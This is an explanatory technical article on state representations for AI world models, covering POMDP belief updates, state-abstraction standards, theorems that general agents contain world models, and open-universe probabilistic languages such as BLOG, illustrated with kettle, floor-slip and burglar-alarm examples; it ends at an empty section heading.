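# Expressive representations for realistic world models in AI systems

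## What a world model is and what makes its representation expressive

A world model predicts future states or observations of an environment, given the actions taken. An AI system with one can compare the likely results of several actions before taking any of them. In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that organisms carry small-scale models of reality in their heads and use them to evaluate what might happen next. Bariach's *When AI & Human Worlds Collide* traces the idea from Craik to a 2018 paper by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber, which showed that an agent could practise inside a model it had learned.

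Every world model has a state representation, which is the information it keeps about the present situation and predicts from. The choice of representation limits everything built on it, because a model cannot predict the consequences of a fact it cannot record. Suppose a household robot's model records where the kettle stands but not whether it holds water. The model can learn how often kettles boil dry, but it cannot predict whether a particular kettle is about to.

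### States, observations and beliefs

The standard vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards. The agent is the system that acts, and the environment is whatever its actions affect. A state is a complete description of the environment at one moment. An observation is what the agent's sensors detect then, which is usually less than the full state. An action is what the agent does, a reward is a number that scores the immediate result, and a policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation.

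*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) brought to AI the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a framework from operations research that combines these pieces. A POMDP is a tuple (S, A, T, R, Ω, O). "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. The table applies the six parts, with illustrative numbers, to a robot that must boil water in a kettle it cannot see into.

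| Part | Meaning | The kettle |
|---|---|---|
| S | The possible states | The kettle holds water or is empty; it is on or off |
| A | The possible actions | Lift the kettle; switch it on |
| T(s, a, s′) | Probability that action a in state s leads to state s′ | Lifting changes nothing; switching on turns the kettle on |
| R(s, a) | Expected immediate reward | +1 for switching on a kettle with water, −10 for an empty one, 0 for lifting |
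| Ω | The possible observations | "Heavy" or "light", from a sensor in the wrist |
| O(s′, a, o) | Probability of observing o after action a has led to s′ | A lift gives "heavy" with probability 0.9 if there is water and 0.2 if there is none |

Many later works, including the survey *World Models* (2026), add a discount factor γ, a number below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less.

Since the robot cannot see the water, it needs a belief state: a probability distribution over true states of the world, given everything observed and done so far. After action a and observation o, the old belief b becomes

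b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b).

The sum gives the probability of each new state, based on the old belief and the action. The factor O then gives more weight to states that make the new observation likely, and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the robot starts with a 0.5 probability that the kettle contains water. It lifts the kettle and reads "heavy", which raises the probability to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or about 0.82. Switching the kettle on now would still lose one point on average, because the penalty for switching on an empty kettle is so large. A second "heavy" reading, if its errors are independent of the first, raises the probability to 0.95 and the expected reward to about +0.5. A robot that acted only on the most probable state would have switched the kettle on after one lift. Kaelbling and colleagues reject that shortcut because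 an agent has to take its own uncertainty into account. Their framework uses the same calculation to evaluate lifting the kettle and switching it on, so it has no special category for actions that gather information.

### The parts of a learned model

Kaelbling and colleagues assumed a complete and correct model of the environment. A robot in a real kitchen has camera images and a record of its own actions, and has to learn the rest. Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic World Modeling*, describe the parts of a learned model as conditional probability distributions. In slightly simplified notation, the main ones are:

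- The encoder, q(zₜ | o₁…oₜ, a₁…aₜ₋₁), turns past observations and actions into a latent state zₜ, a list of numbers whose components have no meaning assigned in advance.
- The transition model, p(zₜ₊₁ | zₜ, aₜ), predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action.
- The decoder, p(oₜ | zₜ), turns a latent state back into an observation such as an image.

The encoder in Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* compressed each frame of 64 × 64 pixels to just 32 numbers. Some models replace the decoder with a smaller prediction head that outputs only a quantity of interest, such as the reward. Researchers disagree on whether reward belongs in the world model. *OpenWorldLib* (2026) counts a reward model among the three core distributions, while Chu and colleagues place both reward and policy outside the world model, as things that use it.

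A planner runs the world model forward by feeding the transition model's predictions back into it, one action at a time. The resulting sequence of predicted future states is called a rollout. *World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tests many visual world models in a common planning loop. One component proposes several action sequences, the world model predicts what the agent would see under each, and another component scores the predictions. The agent carries out the best plan, or in navigation only its first segment, and then plans again from what it actually sees. More rollouts improved performance. For example, on a task where the agent must identify an object seen from an awkward angle, raising the average number of model runs per episode from 3 to 11 increased one fine-tuned video model's success rate from 53% to 61%.

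Planning with a latent state usually relies on rollouts. When the goal is an image, the planner encodes it as a latent state z_g and searches for the H actions that minimise d(f^(H)(z, a), z_g), the distance between the state the model predicts after H steps and the goal. *Representation World Model* (Yuan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives this formulation but presents a system that plans without the search. The system draws a straight line in latent space from the present state to the goal, and a second network predicts the action needed to move from each point on the line to the next. It averaged 98% success on four control benchmarks without a forward transition model.

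### What people call a world model in 2026

Many systems called world models lack some of these parts. Chu and colleagues note that in computer vision a world model is often a generator of video or 3D scenes, whereas in robotics it is learned dynamics for planning and training. For agents built on language models, the whole loop can consist of text. *Neuro-Symbolic Synergy for World Modeling* (2026) represents actions and observations as sentences and approximates the belief state with the task description plus as much recent history as fits in the language model's context. *OpenWorldLib* argues that many tasks satisfy the formal definition without serving the purpose of a world model. In December 2026, the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily reported in *世界模型* ("World Models", 2026) that makers of video generators, robots and game engines had all put the term in their technical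 plans, and that the field still had no accepted standard for comparing the results.

The most widely cited attempt at order is World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), which the company and its co-founder Fei-Fei Li released on 3 June. It sorts systems by what they output:

- Renderers output pixels for human eyes. A video model that turns a prompt into a drone shot of a city is one.
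- Simulators output state, meaning geometry and physics that a program can compute on. Robot controllers and self-driving cars train in them.
- Planners output actions: given an observation and a goal, they choose what to do next.

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) matches these classes to parts of the POMDP. A renderer approximates the observation function O, a simulator approximates the transition function T, and a planner serves as the policy. A system that maps observations straight to actions, without predicting anything in between, is therefore a planner in World Labs' terms but not a world model in the reinforcement-learning sense.

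The Shanghai team also objects that the taxonomy classifies a representation's outputs but leaves open how to build the representation, since one internal model could produce images, states or actions depending on the query. World Labs largely concedes this. It argues in its essay that a model that understands how a cup sits on a table should be able to draw the cup from any angle, predict what a push will do and plan a grasp, because all three rely on the same knowledge. So we can infer little from a system's class about whether its internal state is rich enough for the task.

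### Three meanings of "expressive"

A representation is expressive to the extent that it can describe an environment's situations, describe its regularities, and stay concise. A model can have one of these properties without the others.

One is the ability to tell situations apart. Kaelbling and colleagues give an example with four squares in a row, where the third is the goal and the other three look identical. A move east or west succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise goes the opposite way. If the agent's state held only its current observation, it could not distinguish the three plain squares. A belief state can distinguish them by giving each square a probability. An agent that starts out equally unsure between the three, moves east twice and never sees the goal assigns a probability of 0.736 to the rightmost square, and 0.164 and 0.100 to the others. Its observation is the same as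 at the start, so the difference comes entirely from its memory of the two moves.

Another is the ability to state regularities concisely. A kitchen with 20 yes-or-no facts has 2²⁰ possible states, just over a million, and a full transition table for a single action has about a trillion entries. A language in which one can state "switching on the kettle changes only the kettle" replaces most of that table with one line. Both can describe the same kitchen, but the table takes far more memory and data. Kaelbling and colleagues name this as a weakness of their own methods, which list states one by one instead of composing them from parts. They also point out that letting observations depend on the previous state as well would add no expressive power, because such a model can be converted to the standard form, although with a larger state space.

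Chu and colleagues consider physics the strongest argument for concise languages. Newton's and Maxwell's laws are world models in compact symbolic form, which people can inspect, combine and revise. In a neural network, by contrast, the regularities are implicit in the architecture and weights. Chu and colleagues conclude that a system able to revise its own laws will need symbols. Their argument rests on the history of science, and no experiment yet supports it.

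The remaining property is whether the model can represent the true environment as one of its hypotheses. Learning selects the best candidate from a class of hypotheses, so more data cannot add the true one if the class leaves it out. Chu and colleagues describe predictions that keep failing because "the model class itself is too narrow"; statisticians call such a class misspecified. The kettle robot's state records the water and its rules are short, but its class is misspecified because no hypothesis allows for a housemate emptying the kettle. If someone empties it after the two "heavy" readings and the next lift reads "light", the robot lowers its probability of water only to 0.72, because it can explain the change only as a sensor error.

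### Realistic pictures are weak evidence

These properties are all distinct from visual realism. World Labs, which itself makes visual models, observes that the buildings in a generated drone shot may look flawless from above but fall apart when someone tries to drive between them. Conversely, the Shanghai team notes that a model may infer a compact state that is good enough for decisions and still produce poor images.

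Shang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the gap in *WorldArena* on 14 models of two-armed robot manipulation. They averaged 16 measures of video quality into one score, which correlated at 0.825 with human judgements of the videos, 0.600 with the models' usefulness for generating training data, and only 0.360 with success in planning actions. The last two figures are rough because only six models were tested, on two tasks. The gap also appears in individual models' scores. Wan 2.6, a commercial video generator, had the best image quality (0.68) but a trajectory accuracy of 0.12, while CtrlWorld, which takes robot actions as input, scored 0.35 for image quality and 0.48 for trajectory accuracy. Part of that difference may come from training, because the team could fine-tune a model on its robot data only if the model's training code was available.

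Zhang and colleagues reached a similar result with a different method. In their tests, success depended more on controllability than on how good the video looked. Controllability here means how closely the predicted view matched what the agent saw after the same actions. Even so, a model can have both realistic video and a useful state. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) cites a video-trained system that could plan moves in Go and robot manipulation as a sign that sufficiently advanced generators internalise the causal structure of an environment. Some may well do so, but the evidence is that the system could plan, which the look of its frames would not have shown.

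### Closed worlds, open worlds and Mallah's requirement

How much expressiveness a system needs depends on the world it works in. Richard Mallah distinguishes closed worlds from open ones in the Future of Life Institute's *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* (January 2017), a catalogue of research topics for a conference on beneficial AI. In a closed world, such as chess, an agent deals only with arrangements of elements that it knows exist. Poker is also closed despite its hidden information, because a player who cannot see the other hands still knows every card that could be in them. An open world can contain new or changing entities, relationships and concepts, and an agent must allow for them both when it learns and when it pursues goals. A kitchen is open because a visitor may put down an appliance that the robot's designers never listed. Open-universe probability models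 address part of this problem by representing uncertainty about which objects exist.

For large open-world models, Mallah wants structures that are "sufficiently expressive while remaining conducive to computational efficiency". He also wants people to be able to interpret the models, separately trained systems to be made compatible, and symbolic and neural representations to work together. The models need far too much content for people to enter by hand, so he expects systems to learn most of it with little or no labelling. On safety, he argues that systems in the real world model only a small part of their surroundings and have blind spots that stem from how people built them. He thinks reducing those blind spots makes the systems more trustworthy.

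The passage does not specify how expressive a representation must be or how much computation is acceptable. Expressiveness conflicts with limiting computation, because each added fact that can vary independently at least doubles the number of possible states. A designer has to settle the trade-off case by case.

### The order of the choices

Designing a world model has a natural order, because each decision narrows the next. The designer first decides what the state must distinguish, based on the decisions the system will make and the harms it must avoid. These requirements guide the choice of form, which can be an explicit language of objects, relations and programs, a latent state learned by a neural network, or a mixture. The designer then chooses a training target. A model can learn to reconstruct images, predict later latent states or predict rewards, and each target preserves different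 facts. Images never show the water in the kettle, so a model trained to reconstruct them may lose that information, but training on rewards that depend on the water may preserve it.

The designer then estimates how much memory, computation and data the representation needs, and often has to go back and choose a less demanding one. Next, the designer tests the model's predictions and checks whether its state still holds the distinctions that safety depends on. A planner can act on the model only after these tests, and it needs some protection in case the model cannot represent the real environment. Guaranteeing safety also requires a link between the model's internal states and the concepts people use to express what must not happen.

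## Deciding what the state must distinguish

According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), a world model needs only the properties relevant to its purpose. The designer has to work out which properties those are. The system can safely treat two situations as one if every prediction and decision it will have to make comes out the same in both. A state is sufficient if it keeps everything from the past that matters for a stated set of predictions or decisions, so a state that is sufficient for carrying towels can be dangerously incomplete for carrying hot oil.

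### Why a belief state is enough for any reward

The belief state is sufficient for an unusually large set of decisions. Given the transition probabilities T and the observation probabilities O, the update formula computes the new belief b′ from nothing but the old belief b, the action a and the observation o. Suppose two different histories end in the same belief. One robot has lifted a kettle twice, another has lifted it once and heard water slosh, and both now put the probability of water at 0.95. For any action a, three things are then equal for the two robots:

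- the expected immediate reward, Σₛ b(s) R(s, a);
- the probability of each observation, Pr(o | a, b) = Σₛ′ O(s′, a, o) Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s);
- the new belief b′ after each observation.

All three depend on the history only through b. The same is true at the next step, starting from b′, and at every later step. So any rule for choosing future actions has the same expected total reward after either history, and the agent loses nothing by forgetting which one occurred.

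The argument works for any reward function R, and R does not appear in the update formula. The robot's existing beliefs will therefore still support the best possible decisions if someone changes its goal after installation. But the new reward must depend only on the actions and the states in S. If S records only whether the kettle holds water, a belief over S is no help to a robot that must now avoid boiling dirty water. For a limit of two boilings a day, S would need to include a count of the day's boilings. The result also assumes that T and O are correct.

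### Four standards for merging situations

A belief contains a probability for every possible state, which can be too many numbers to store or update. Researchers have defined several standards for deciding which situations to merge, and these standards differ in how much information they discard.

Bisimulation, which computer scientists first used to compare concurrent programs, is the strictest of the four criteria described here. Two hidden states are bisimilar if, for every action, they give the same expected reward, produce the same observations with the same probabilities, and have the same chance of moving into each group of bisimilar states. An algorithm can find these groups by first grouping states with the same rewards and observations, then repeatedly splitting any group whose members have different chances of reaching another group, until no more splits are needed. Bisimulation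 discards only details that no sensor detects and that influence nothing else, such as which factory made the kettle. It separates two states even if their only difference is a transition probability of 0.300 rather than 0.301. The usual version for fully observed worlds drops the condition on observations, so a model can also ignore irrelevant details that are visible, such as the kettle's colour.

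Predictive state representations, which Littman, Sutton and Singh introduced in 2001, define the state as a set of predictions about future observations, without using hidden states. Each prediction gives the probability of a test, which *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) defines as a sequence of actions together with an event in the observations that follow. For example, a test might consist of two lifts and the event that at least one of them reads "heavy". Two histories count as the same if every test has the same probability after both.

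A predictive state can merge more than bisimulation with observations does. For example, one machine tosses a coin and hides it under a cup, while another tosses the coin only when someone lifts the cup. Their hidden states develop differently, so they are not bisimilar, but no sequence of actions can reveal which machine is which. A predictive state discards any difference that never reaches the sensors, which is a risk when harm is out of sight. If steam from a kettle slowly rots a shelf that no camera can see, no test covers the damage unless the designer adds it to the observations.

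Value equivalence compares whole models. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define it with the Bellman operator, a one-step calculation that planners use repeatedly. Given a policy π and a function v that assigns a number to each state, it computes

B_π v(s) = E[r(s, A) + γ v(S′)],

which is the expected reward for one step plus the discounted value of where that step leads. Two models are value equivalent, for a set of policies and a set of functions, if they give the same result for every combination. They may disagree about everything else.

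Adding policies or functions leaves fewer equivalent models, until only the true one remains. For |S| states, |A| actions, m suitably independent policies and k independent functions, Grimm and colleagues prove that the set of remaining transition models has at most |S|(|S||A| − mk) dimensions. The kettle robot's world, with four states and two actions, has 24 free transition probabilities. With two independent policies, two functions leave at most 16 dimensions, three leave 8 and four leave none. Having several equivalent models to choose from matters when a model is too small to capture everything, because the one that best fits the data may get the values wrong even if another of the same size would get them right.

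A year later, the same group's *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) relaxed the standard by requiring a model only to give the correct long-run value of each policy under one given reward. The training of the game-playing system MuZero approximates this standard. Many different models can meet it, even when it covers every policy, and an optimal plan in any of those models is also optimal in the real environment. The model can give arbitrary dynamics to any part of the state that never affects value, such as the background of an image.

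Under the loosest standard in Li, Walsh and Littman's *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (2006), two states may merge if the same action is optimal in both. This discards how good the action is, what it leads to and how bad the alternatives are. It is enough for storing a finished policy but not for making a new plan. Suppose a junction leads to two corridors, one worth 1 and the other 0.2, and the best action in both is to walk straight on. If the corridors are merged, a planner at the junction has no reason to prefer either one. Li and colleagues show that the best policy in such a merged model can be suboptimal in the original. Also requiring the best action to have the same value in both states solves this problem.

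### What happens when the goal changes

A robot often crosses a floor that is wet with probability 0.2. It earns a reward of 1 for crossing fast and 0.8 for crossing slowly. If it crosses fast when the floor is wet, it slips with probability 0.3. Otherwise, it never slips.

As long as the robot carries towels, a slip does no harm. Crossing fast is then best on any floor, so a model can merge wet and dry floors into one state and even leave out slipping. Value equivalence and the best-action standard both allow this, but bisimulation and predictive states do not if the robot has a sensor that registers slips, because the two floors then lead to different observations.

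Now someone gives the robot hot oil to carry, and a slip costs 10. Crossing a wet floor fast earns 1 − 0.3 × 10 = −2 on average. The result depends on what the model has kept:

| What the model contains | What the robot does | Average reward | Slips per 100 crossings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about slipping | Always goes fast | 0.4 | 6 |
| Only the average risk of a slip, 0.06 | Always goes slowly | 0.8 | 0 |
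| The condition of the floor | Goes slowly when it is wet | 0.96 | 0 |

The first robot expects a reward of 1 per crossing. If the model learned only from rewards, more practice with towels would not correct this expectation, because slips did not affect those rewards.

The second robot is safe only because the penalty for spilling oil is so high. Using its average-risk model, it goes slowly only when the penalty for a slip is above 3.33, whereas on a floor known to be wet, slowing down is worthwhile for any penalty above 0.67. If the penalty were 2, the second robot would always go fast, slip six times in 100 crossings and earn 0.88, while a robot that could tell wet from dry would earn 0.96.

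So a merge that is safe for one goal can become unsafe when the goal or the constraints change. Suppose the towel robot's owner decides that it may slip on at most one crossing in 100. The first model cannot predict whether the robot will comply. With the second, the robot can go fast on only one crossing in six, and with the third it can go fast on every dry floor. Before training, a designer should list the goals and constraints the system might later receive, and keep any distinction that is relevant to at least one of them. Value equivalence can accommodate such a list. If the designer includes "has the robot slipped?" among the functions the model must get right, the model has to learn the risk of slipping even while slips carry no penalty.

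### What capable agents must have learned

Listing every future goal is hard, but a sufficiently capable agent might learn the necessary distinctions anyway. Researchers disagree about whether it needs a model at all. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can emerge without explicit representations. Others often cite the good regulator theorem of Conant and Ashby (1970) as proof that every good controller contains a model of what it controls. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) object that the "model" in that theorem can be a rule that picks the same action in every state, and they prove a stronger result.

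They assume an environment with finitely many states, all fully observed, with fixed transition probabilities, at least two actions and some route from every state to every other. The agent receives a goal and chooses its actions deterministically. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as eventually reaching the kitchen and then immediately switching on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth n is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent must succeed with at least 1 − δ times the best achievable probability. Anyone who can query the agent's policy can then estimate each transition probability P with an error of at most

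√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The proof treats the agent's choices as bets. For example, to estimate the probability that a fast robot slips on a wet floor, an observer can give the agent a goal it can achieve in two ways. The agent's first action commits it either to making ten fast crossings with at most r slips or to making ten with more than r. A competent agent chooses the likelier option. If the slip probability is 0.3, "more than 2" has a 62% chance when r = 2, and "at most 3" has a 65% chance when r = 3. The agent therefore switches from "more than r" to "at most r" at r = 3, and the observer can infer that the slip probability is near 3/10. More crossings make the estimate finer, but a less competent agent may switch too early or too late.

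For that slip probability and δ = 0.1, the error bound is about 0.07 at depth 101 and 0.02 at depth 1,001. For an event with probability 0.001, however, the bound at depth 101 is nearly 0.005, almost five times the probability itself. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that imperfect agents need not learn such rare transitions. Many serious accidents are rare, and many are also irreversible, which the theorem excludes by assuming a route back from every state.

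A companion theorem shows that agents that care only about the next state can be optimal without any recoverable model, because they only need to know which action is most likely to succeed. For agents with longer goals, the result seems to hold even when some of its assumptions fail. Richens and colleagues tested agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply to them, but the average error of the recovered model still fell roughly as 1/√n as they mastered deeper goals. The team concludes that there is no "model-free" path to general agents, since an agent that generalises to long tasks must learn a model implicitly even if nobody builds one in.

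An agent may also face a familiar goal in a changed environment. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that makes a single decision to maximise a known utility in an environment of causally linked variables. Someone then intervenes on the environment, for example by fixing a variable's value, transforming it, or choosing at random between several such changes. The agent knows which intervention took place but cannot retrain. The paper's proof assumes that the decision does not affect the variables that determine utility, and that no single policy is best in every environment.

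If the agent chooses optimally after every such intervention, then for almost all tasks of this kind, its policies are enough to recover the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that influence utility. If its expected utility is up to δ below the optimum, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow linearly with δ for small δ, and some weak causal links may be missing. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that a causal model with small errors suffices to find policies whose expected utility is correspondingly close to the optimum.

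This proof relies on finding the point at which the agent is indifferent between two decisions. Suppose the oil robot cannot see the floor, and its known utility includes the average loss from a slip. An experimenter mops the floor with probability q and otherwise makes sure it is dry. If mopping leaves the floor wet with probability w, going fast gives an average utility of 1 − 3qw and going slowly gives 0.8. A robot that switches to going slowly at q = 0.13 must therefore be acting on w = 0.5. The experimenter then repeats the procedure, but prevents mopping with probability q instead of mopping. If the robot now switches at q = 0.67, the floor is wet only 10% of the time without mopping. The difference between 50% and 10% shows that mopping makes floors wet. Richens and Everitt apply the same method to every variable, working backwards from those that affect utility directly.

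Adapting to interventions takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals. If two variables change within the same time step, the transition probabilities generally do not reveal which one causes the other. As the 2025 paper points out, an agent can plan for any goal without knowing the causal direction. If someone intervenes on one of the variables, however, the agent may need to know it.

Both theorems show that an outsider could extract certain information from a policy, but not that the agent uses this information to plan. They also take the list of states or variables as given and assume the agent is competent across a very large range of goals or interventions, so they do not apply to a robot trained only to carry towels. The 2024 theorem covers only decisions that do not change the environment. This limitation is less serious, because Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the result in 2025 to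 sequences of decisions that do change it, as *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) reports.

Neither theorem shows that an agent keeps track of hidden facts, which is a bigger gap. The 2025 proof assumes that nothing is hidden. The 2024 proof allows hidden variables, but the agent has to learn only their causes and probabilities. A robot that knows exactly how often mopping wets a floor, but cannot tell whether the floor ahead is wet, will go slowly everywhere. It satisfies the theorem but earns 0.8 instead of 0.96. Richens and colleagues left open what an agent in a partly hidden environment would have to learn.

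### When part of the world is hidden

Three papers from 2026 address that question. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the 2025 theorem to agents that act partly at random and receive only observations, but its bound is somewhat weaker. For the slip probability of 0.3, an agent with δ = 0.1 needs goals of depth 201 to guarantee an error of about 0.07, roughly twice the depth a deterministic agent needs. The theorem also requires δ to be below ½, because an agent that chose between the two bets by tossing a coin would reveal nothing.

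The extended theorem holds even in a world where every state looks identical, which Cifuentes admits is counterintuitive. It holds because the goals refer to hidden states and have no deadline. An optimal agent can make one informed choice at the start and then move at random until the required events happen. It needs to know the odds but not which state it is in, and it can achieve a goal without noticing. Cifuentes points out that the conclusion fails if the goals refer to observations instead, and may fail if the agent has a deadline. So the result does not show that the agent's internal state tracks its situation.

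Nayebi explains that the original proof fails when states are hidden, because the agent's choice then depends on a mixture of all the states its observations allow, and different hidden dynamics can produce the same behaviour. Nayebi therefore has the agent bet on whether tests succeed, using the kind of tests found in predictive state representations. If a test succeeds with probability p, and m = |p − ½|, then an agent that picks the worse bet with probability w loses a fraction 4mw/(1 + 2m) of the best achievable success rate.

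Suppose a test has probability 0.8 after one history and 0.2 after another. An agent whose memory is the same after both must bet the same way, so it loses 37.5% on average however it bets. An agent that loses less must therefore remember something that distinguishes the two histories. Because the argument uses average losses, it applies even to agents that sometimes fail badly. Unlike Cifuentes's result, it concerns what the agent remembers about its own situation.

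What an agent must remember depends on how it is tested. A fast robot slips with probability 0.3 on a wet floor and 0 on a dry one. For a single crossing, "no slip" is the better bet on both floors, so the robot doesn't need to tell them apart. It does need to when betting on whether it will slip at least once in three crossings of the same floor, because that probability is 0.66 on a wet floor and still 0 on a dry one. Nayebi accepts that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish states that its goals never test.

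Yamin and colleagues study decisions rather than predictions. In their setting, one hidden condition stays fixed throughout an episode, and the agent has to infer it from experience. Suppose the oil robot passes a warning sign if the floor is wet, and later reaches the edge of the floor, which looks the same wet or dry. If its memory were also the same in both cases, it would choose its speed with the same probabilities, and it would often be wrong in one of them.

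Suppose the robot's expected reward is within ε of the best possible on each floor, any policy that good reaches the edge with probability at least ρ, and the right action there beats the wrong one by at least g. Ignoring discounting, the theorem implies that the distributions of the robot's memory at the edge for the two floors must differ by at least 1 − 2ε/(ρg), on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. For the oil robot, g is 0.2, the advantage of going fast on a dry floor. If it always reaches the edge and ε is 0.05, the distributions must differ by at least 0.5. With towels, going fast is best on both floors, so the robot can forget the sign.

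The bound applies to any kind of memory, including one that does not store probabilities. But a memory that separates wet from dry need not contain a model of what happens in either case. To guarantee that it does, Yamin and colleagues add goals that each test one prediction about the next step, and assume that the memory is good enough to estimate how well every action would serve each goal. One can then decode approximate transition probabilities from the memory, but only for the features of the next state that the added goals test.

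## Choosing a language of objects, relations and programs

Once designers know what the state must distinguish, they must choose how to record it. One option is an explicit language, such as logic, probability tables or computer code, whose symbols have meanings that people can look up. These languages differ in which situations they can describe and how long the descriptions must be.

### From lists of states to programs

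The plainest explicit model is a list of states with a table of transitions between them. A propositional language instead builds each state from a fixed set of facts, such as "kettle A holds water". Bayesian networks, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed, add probabilities to such facts. A network links each variable to its parents, the variables that directly influence it, and has a table of probabilities for every combination of the parents' values. The probability of a complete situation is the product of one entry from each table:

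P(x₁, …, xₙ) = Πᵢ P(xᵢ | parents(Xᵢ)).

If each variable has few parents, these tables are exponentially smaller than a list of all situations. But the set of variables is fixed, so a second kettle needs its own copy of every variable and table.

First-order logic separates objects from the facts about them. For example, the sentence

∀k (On(k) ∧ ¬HoldsWater(k)) ⇒ Overheats(k)

covers every kettle k, however many there are. A closed-universe model assumes that its names cover all the objects and that different names refer to different objects. An open-universe model assumes neither. Stuart Russell's *Unifying Logic and Probability* (2015) illustrates the difference with a system that knows only that Bill is the father of William and the father of Junior. In a closed universe, Bill has exactly two children. In an open one he has at least one, because William and Junior may be the same person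 and Bill may have other children.

| Language | What it can describe | Example |
|---|---|---|
| List of states | Whole situations, one by one | State 17: kettle A is full and off, kettle B is empty and on |
| Propositional, including Bayesian networks | A fixed set of facts and the links between them | Separate tables for kettle A and kettle B |
| First-order, closed universe | Rules for all objects on a known list | One rule for every listed kettle |
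| First-order, open universe | The same rules, plus uncertainty about which objects exist | A visitor may have brought a third kettle |
| General programs | Any process a computer can run | Water heats up step by step until a switch cuts the power |

According to Russell, the rules of chess take up about one page in first-order logic, 10⁵ pages in propositional logic and 10³⁸ pages as a finite automaton, which is a list of states and transitions. First-order logic can use a single relation, On(p, c, x, y, t), to express that a piece p of colour c is on square (x, y) at move t, and can then state rules for all pieces and squares at once. Propositional logic needs a separate symbol for each combination of six kinds of piece, two colours and 64 squares, or 768 symbols for every move. The automaton has to list whole board positions.

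### Why short models need less data

Russell considers concise models easier to learn. One reason is that a general rule can draw on evidence from many objects. Suppose 1,000 houses have the same type of burglar alarm, and four probabilities describe how it responds to burglaries and earthquakes. A propositional model has 4,000 probabilities to estimate, each from the few burglaries at one house. A first-order model has only four, and burglaries at all the houses help to estimate them.

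Another reason is that there are fewer short models to choose from. At most 2ᴸ models have a description of L bits. By a standard result in learning theory, if a learner picks one of them that fits N independent examples perfectly, then with probability 1 − δ its error rate is at most

(L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / N.

The number of examples that guarantees a given accuracy therefore grows roughly in proportion to L. By this measure, the propositional rules of chess could require about 100,000 times as many examples as the first-order rules. This worst-case guarantee only helps if the language contains a short and accurate model of the environment.

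Gupta, Pallagani and colleagues (2026), in *On Sample-Efficient Generalized Planning via Learned Transition Models*, trained models to predict the next state in planning puzzles, then tested them on larger problems. Each model described states using either a vector with a fixed slot for each object or a summary of the relations between objects. After training on problems with 4 to 7 blocks, the best relational model solved half of the problems with 9 to 17 blocks, and the fixed-slot models solved none. But neither kind solved any of the larger problems in a package-delivery puzzle. The system also relied on hand-written action rules to turn each predicted state into a legal action.

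### An alarm model with an unknown number of houses

BLOG, short for Bayesian logic, is a language for open-universe models that Brian Milch, Russell and colleagues introduced in 2005. Russell explains it with an alarm model based on an example of Pearl's. The model has three dependency statements, which specify how likely each fact is:

- Burglary(h) ~ Bernoulli(0.003): each house h has a 0.3% chance of a burglary.
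- Earthquake(r) ~ Bernoulli(0.002): each geological region r has a 0.2% chance of an earthquake.
- Alarm(h) ~ CPT[…](Earthquake(FaultRegion(h)), Burglary(h)): the chance that the alarm at h sounds depends on whether there is an earthquake in its region and a burglary at the house.

In this conditional probability table (CPT), the chance of an alarm is 0.9 with both a burglary and an earthquake, 0.8 with only a burglary, 0.4 with only an earthquake and 0.01 with neither.

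The function FaultRegion links each house to its region, so the model can combine evidence from several houses. If one alarm sounds and nothing is known about the other houses, the probability of an earthquake in that region rises from 0.2% to about 6%. If two alarms sound in the same region, it rises to 68%. If the two alarms sound in different regions, the probability is about 6% for each region.

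So far, someone still has to list the houses and regions. Two number statements remove that requirement:

- #Region ~ UniformInt(1, 3): there are one, two or three regions, with equal probability.
- #House(FaultRegion = r) ~ UniformInt(0, 4): each region has between zero and four houses, with equal probability.

The five statements describe how to generate possible worlds at random. In Russell's example, the process first draws two regions (probability 1/3) and no earthquake in either (0.998 each). It then draws one house per region (0.2 each), no burglary at the first house (0.997) and a burglary at the second (0.003). The product of these probabilities is about 0.0000397. Russell stops there, but a complete world also needs a value for each alarm. If the first alarm is silent (0.99) and the second sounds (0.8), the probability of the world is about 0.0000315.

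Each object also records the statement and the other objects that produced it. For example, the third house in the second region is ⟨House, ⟨FaultRegion, ⟨Region, 2⟩⟩, 3⟩. Because of this record, only one sequence of choices can produce any given world. Otherwise, computing a world's probability would require adding up the probabilities of all the sequences that lead to it.

The number of worlds with non-zero probability follows from the same recipe. A house has four possible conditions, because it may or may not have a burglary and its alarm may or may not sound. A region with n houses therefore has 4ⁿ combinations, and twice as many when we include the earthquake. Allowing for zero to four houses gives

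2 × (1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256) = 682

possibilities per region. With one, two or three regions, the total is

682 + 682² + 682³ = 317,680,374.

Five short statements assign a probability to each of more than 317 million worlds. If a number statement has no upper limit, the number of worlds is infinite, but every well-formed BLOG model still defines exactly one probability distribution. To answer a question, BLOG's general algorithm moves at random between partial descriptions of worlds, adding and removing objects. It converges to the right answer under mild conditions, but Russell admits that it is too slow for most real applications.

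### Detecting nuclear tests

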